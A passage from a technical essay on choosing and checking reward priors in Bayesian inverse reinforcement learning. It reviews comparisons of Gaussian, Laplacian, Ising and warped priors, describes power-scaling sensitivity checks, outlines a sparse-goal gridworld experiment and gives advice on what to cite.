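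Meta-learning methods also learn from related tasks, but without knowing those tasks' rewards. According to Mandyam and colleagues, the ones that generalise to new tasks produce a single estimate rather than a posterior, so they don't supply a prior that a Bayesian study could use directly.

### Rewards that the expert never reveals

When only a few unknown rewards matter, it is better to think about each one individually. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) consider an expert who knows more than the imitator. In their example, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which door is which, so it never stops to listen for the tiger, and the demonstrations contain no information about the penalty for listening.

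Vuorio and colleagues give such costs their own prior, as a fraction of the largest reward. The prior's exact shape matters little here. At γ = 0.9, opening a random door returns −40.5 on average, while listening first with perfect hearing returns 9 minus the cost of listening. Listening first is therefore better whenever its expected cost is below 49.5.

### Changes over time

Shehab and colleagues have two priors, one favouring few changes in the reward and the other favouring few features. Both represent beliefs about rewards over time, not a belief that few states are goals.

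The algorithm that prefers few reward changes needs a lot of data. In a gridworld of 25 squares where the reward changed five times in 50 steps, it found all five changes when given the exact policy or eight million demonstrations. It found an average of 3.5 changes with one million demonstrations and only 1.1 with 200,000. Preferring few changes therefore leads to an oversimplified history when data are limited.

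The low-rank prior was tested by moving the learned reward to a grid with added barriers and scoring how well the resulting policy predicted the true expert (higher is better). The true reward scored −1.250, the reward learned with the low-rank prior scored −1.252, and keeping the policy from the old grid scored −1.285. A method that assumes Gaussian random walks scored −1.355, even though the true weights did follow Gaussian random walks. But that method also restricted the reward to depend only on the state, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the prior.

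### Warped Gaussian processes

A warped Gaussian process applies an increasing function to the values of an ordinary Gaussian process. This changes the shape of the prior but keeps the rewards of similar states correlated. For example, cubing a N(0, 1) value and dividing by √15 gives a reward with variance 1. About 53% of such rewards are within 0.1 of zero, compared with 8% for a Gaussian, and about 1 in 79 are more than 4 from zero. If the original values of two states have a correlation of 0.61, their rewards have a correlation of 0.45.

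Warping a Gaussian prior usually eliminates the exact formulas for the posterior. IRL with a Boltzmann expert has no such formulas even without warping, so this is less of a drawback there than in ordinary regression. If the researcher knows a reward's sign, as with the penalty for a collision, warping with an exponential function gives the reward's magnitude a lognormal prior.

### The few direct comparisons

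Ramachandran and Amir compared three priors on adventure games in which an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards and traps. The Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, gave clearly lower error in the learned rewards than the uniform or Gaussian prior. This test is fairer than most because they built the games from a database of common-sense knowledge instead of drawing rewards from one of the priors. But the Ising prior differs from the Gaussian in shape as well as in linking states, so either difference could explain the result. The Gaussian prior's assumption that rewards are independent is the more likely reason it did worse, because neighbouring states had so much in common.

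In their 2011 experiments, Choi and Kim compared a uniform prior with the Gaussian that had generated the true weights. The Gaussian reduced the error in the estimated weights in all ten comparisons. In one comparison, with 36 weights, the error of the MAP estimate fell from 4.45 to 0.83. Most of that improvement may come from the prior's scale. The true weights had a variance of 0.1, while a uniform distribution over their permitted range, −1 to 1, has a variance of 0.33. Setting every weight to zero would have given an error of about 1.9, less than half the uniform prior's. The Gaussian prior also led to better policies in seven of the ten comparisons and worse policies in three.

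Choi and Kim's 2012 paper is more informative about the prior's shape, because its true rewards didn't come from a Gaussian. On a simulated highway with three driving styles, the learned policies fell short of the best possible return by 0.35 with a uniform prior and 0.36 with a standard normal one. For a new driver, the figures were 0.32 and 0.30. Both differences are within the margin of error. However, the highway had only six features, so the data may have outweighed either prior.

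### Checks an author can run

The easiest way to check a prior requires no demonstrations. A study can draw a few hundred reward functions from the prior, compute the Boltzmann policy for each, and look at the resulting behaviour. Useful summaries include how often one action has a probability above 95% and how many different places the simulated experts end up in. In a driving study, for example, the prior is wrong if the simulated drivers all look reckless or all look random.

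The next step is to halve and double the prior's standard deviation while keeping β fixed, since only their product affects behaviour. Stating that product in the paper helps readers.

The next step is to change the prior's shape while keeping its variance the same. The effect will still depend partly on how scale is measured. In the two-action example, the MAP difference is 0.66 under a Laplacian with the Gaussian's variance, but 0.83 under one with the Gaussian's median absolute reward. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on which measure is matched.

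A fourth check is power-scaling, which Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, propose for Bayesian models in general. It raises the prior density to a power α close to 1 and measures how much the posterior moves. There is usually no need to run the inference again. Each existing posterior sample r gets a weight of

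p(r)^(α − 1)

and the weighted samples approximate the new posterior. The same can be done for the likelihood, which is roughly like having more or fewer demonstrations.

For a Gaussian prior, power-scaling only divides the standard deviation by √α, so it is a quick way to test the scale and can't replace a change of shape. It has no effect on a uniform prior. Here are its effects in the two-action example, using larger changes than Kallioinen and colleagues recommend so that the pattern is clear:

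| Quantity | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP difference, 8 As in 10 | 1.21 | 1.08 | 0.90 |
| MAP difference, 80 As in 100 | 1.37 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Posterior variance of the sum of the rewards | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the same for any number of choices, and raising the likelihood to a power wouldn't change it either. This is how an unidentified direction appears in a power-scaling check. Authors should therefore apply power-scaling to the quantities they report, such as choice probabilities or the return in a new environment, as well as to individual rewards.

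The weights become unreliable when there are many rewards. With 100 independent Gaussian rewards and few data, the logarithm of the weights has a standard deviation of about 0.7 at α = 1.1, which is manageable. At α = 2 it is about 7, and a handful of samples would dominate. Kallioinen and colleagues use a smoothed form of the weights that produces a warning when this happens. They also advise against adjusting a prior repeatedly until the warnings stop.

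### A test with sparse goals

One experiment can combine these checks, with true rewards that don't come from the Gaussian prior. It could use a grid of 100 squares, where four are goals with a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The agent can move in four directions or stay, no square ends the episode, γ is 0.9, and the expert follows the Boltzmann model with β = 2. An expert next to a goal, with no other goal nearby, enters it roughly 80% of the time, so the demonstrations contain some mistakes.

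Use three kinds of world, with 50 random examples of each:

- four scattered goals, which test the shape
- four goals in a two-by-two block, which test independence
- independent N(0, 0.04) rewards, which check the code, because the Gaussian prior should do best there on average

In the sparse worlds, the root mean square of the rewards is 0.2. The experiment would compare four priors with mean zero and that standard deviation: an independent Gaussian, an independent Laplacian, a spike-and-slab with q = 0.1, and a Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 between adjacent squares. The chance that a given square has a reward above 1 is about 1 in 3.5 million under either Gaussian, 1 in 2,400 under the Laplacian and 1 in 180 under the spike-and-slab. The experiment would repeat this comparison with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, and with 1, 5 and 25 demonstrations of 20 steps each. That makes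 5,400 runs, which is feasible on a grid this small. Every prior should get the same worlds and demonstrations, so that differences between priors aren't due to luck.

A reward function drawn from the independent Gaussian prior typically has about ten squares worth at least half as much as the best one. One drawn from the spike-and-slab prior typically has two or three, which is closer to the truth.

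Behaviour can't reveal the overall level of the rewards here, so subtract the average over all squares from the true rewards and from each posterior sample before comparing them. Then report:

| Quantity | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Return of the learned policy (random = 0, best = 100) | Shows whether the prior matters for imitation |
| The same return after adding walls | Shows whether it matters for transfer |
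| Log probability of choices left out of the training data | Compares all the priors on the same scale |
| Coverage of 90% intervals, separately for goals and empty squares | Overall coverage can hide failure at the goals |
| Average estimated gap between goals and empty squares (true value 1) | Shows how far the prior shrinks large rewards |
| Change in each of these when the standard deviation doubles | Allows a comparison of scale with shape |

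Measuring coverage separately for goals and empty squares matters because 96% of the squares are empty, so a method could miss every goal and still cover 96% of the true rewards. Bajgar and colleagues reported the density of the true reward in their tests, but that measure isn't suitable here because the spike at zero gives an exact zero an infinite density.

It is best to decide in advance how large a difference matters, such as five points of return. If changing the prior's shape makes less difference than that at every scale, the author has a good reason to keep the Gaussian for similar tasks. If the Gaussian does well on the original grid but badly after the walls are added, the author can still use it for imitation, but shouldn't recommend the learned reward for new environments.

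### What to cite

Few of the usual citations for an "independent Gaussian prior" support every part of it. This table gives a supporting reference for each claim.

| Claim | Reference | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior makes inference tractable | Qiao and Beling | A convex quadratic programme when the expert's actions are optimal | Easy inference with a Boltzmann expert, or a prior mean of zero |
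| The Gaussian has maximum entropy | Jaynes, *The central, Gaussian or normal distribution* | The bell shape, given a known mean and variance | Any particular variance |
| Independent rewards have maximum entropy | Ramachandran and Amir | Independence when nothing else is known | The bell shape |
| Similar states have similar rewards | Levine and colleagues | Correlated rewards, through the kernel | A Gaussian over another process with the same kernel |
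| Returns are nearly normal | Gerber, or Katriel | Normal discounted returns as γ approaches 1, for independent, identically distributed rewards | A Gaussian prior on Q-values |
| Q-values are nearly normal | Dearden and colleagues, for the assumption about returns only | Treating returns as normal when γ is close to 1 | A Gaussian prior on Q-values, since theirs is a Student's t |
| The prior is customary | Choi and Kim, 2011 | That the Gaussian is one of the standard options | That it is the only one, or that it is correct |

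Citations showing that a Gaussian prior is customary are easy to find, but they do little to justify using one. Choi and Kim's 2011 advice on when to use a Gaussian or Laplacian prior reappears almost word for word in their 2012 paper and in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Vuorio and colleagues also put a Gaussian prior on reward weights, but when they call a Gaussian typical for regression problems, they are referring to their model of the reward given the weights. Their "Laplace approximation" is a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, so it isn't an example of a Laplacian prior. Uniform priors are common too, so "a common choice" is safer than "the standard choice".

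An author who chose the Gaussian for convenience can simply write:

> We place independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation σ on the rewards because this simplifies computation. We do not claim that the true rewards are normally distributed or independent.

The scale deserves its own sentence, with the author's numbers in place of these:

> With β = 1 and σ = 0.5, experts simulated from this prior choose one action more than 95% of the time in 12% of states, which seems reasonable for this task.

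If the author has run the checks, the results are a better defence than any citation:

> Replacing the Gaussian with a Laplacian of equal variance changed the learned policy's return by 1%, and doubling σ changed it by 6%. We did not test how well the learned rewards transfer to other environments.
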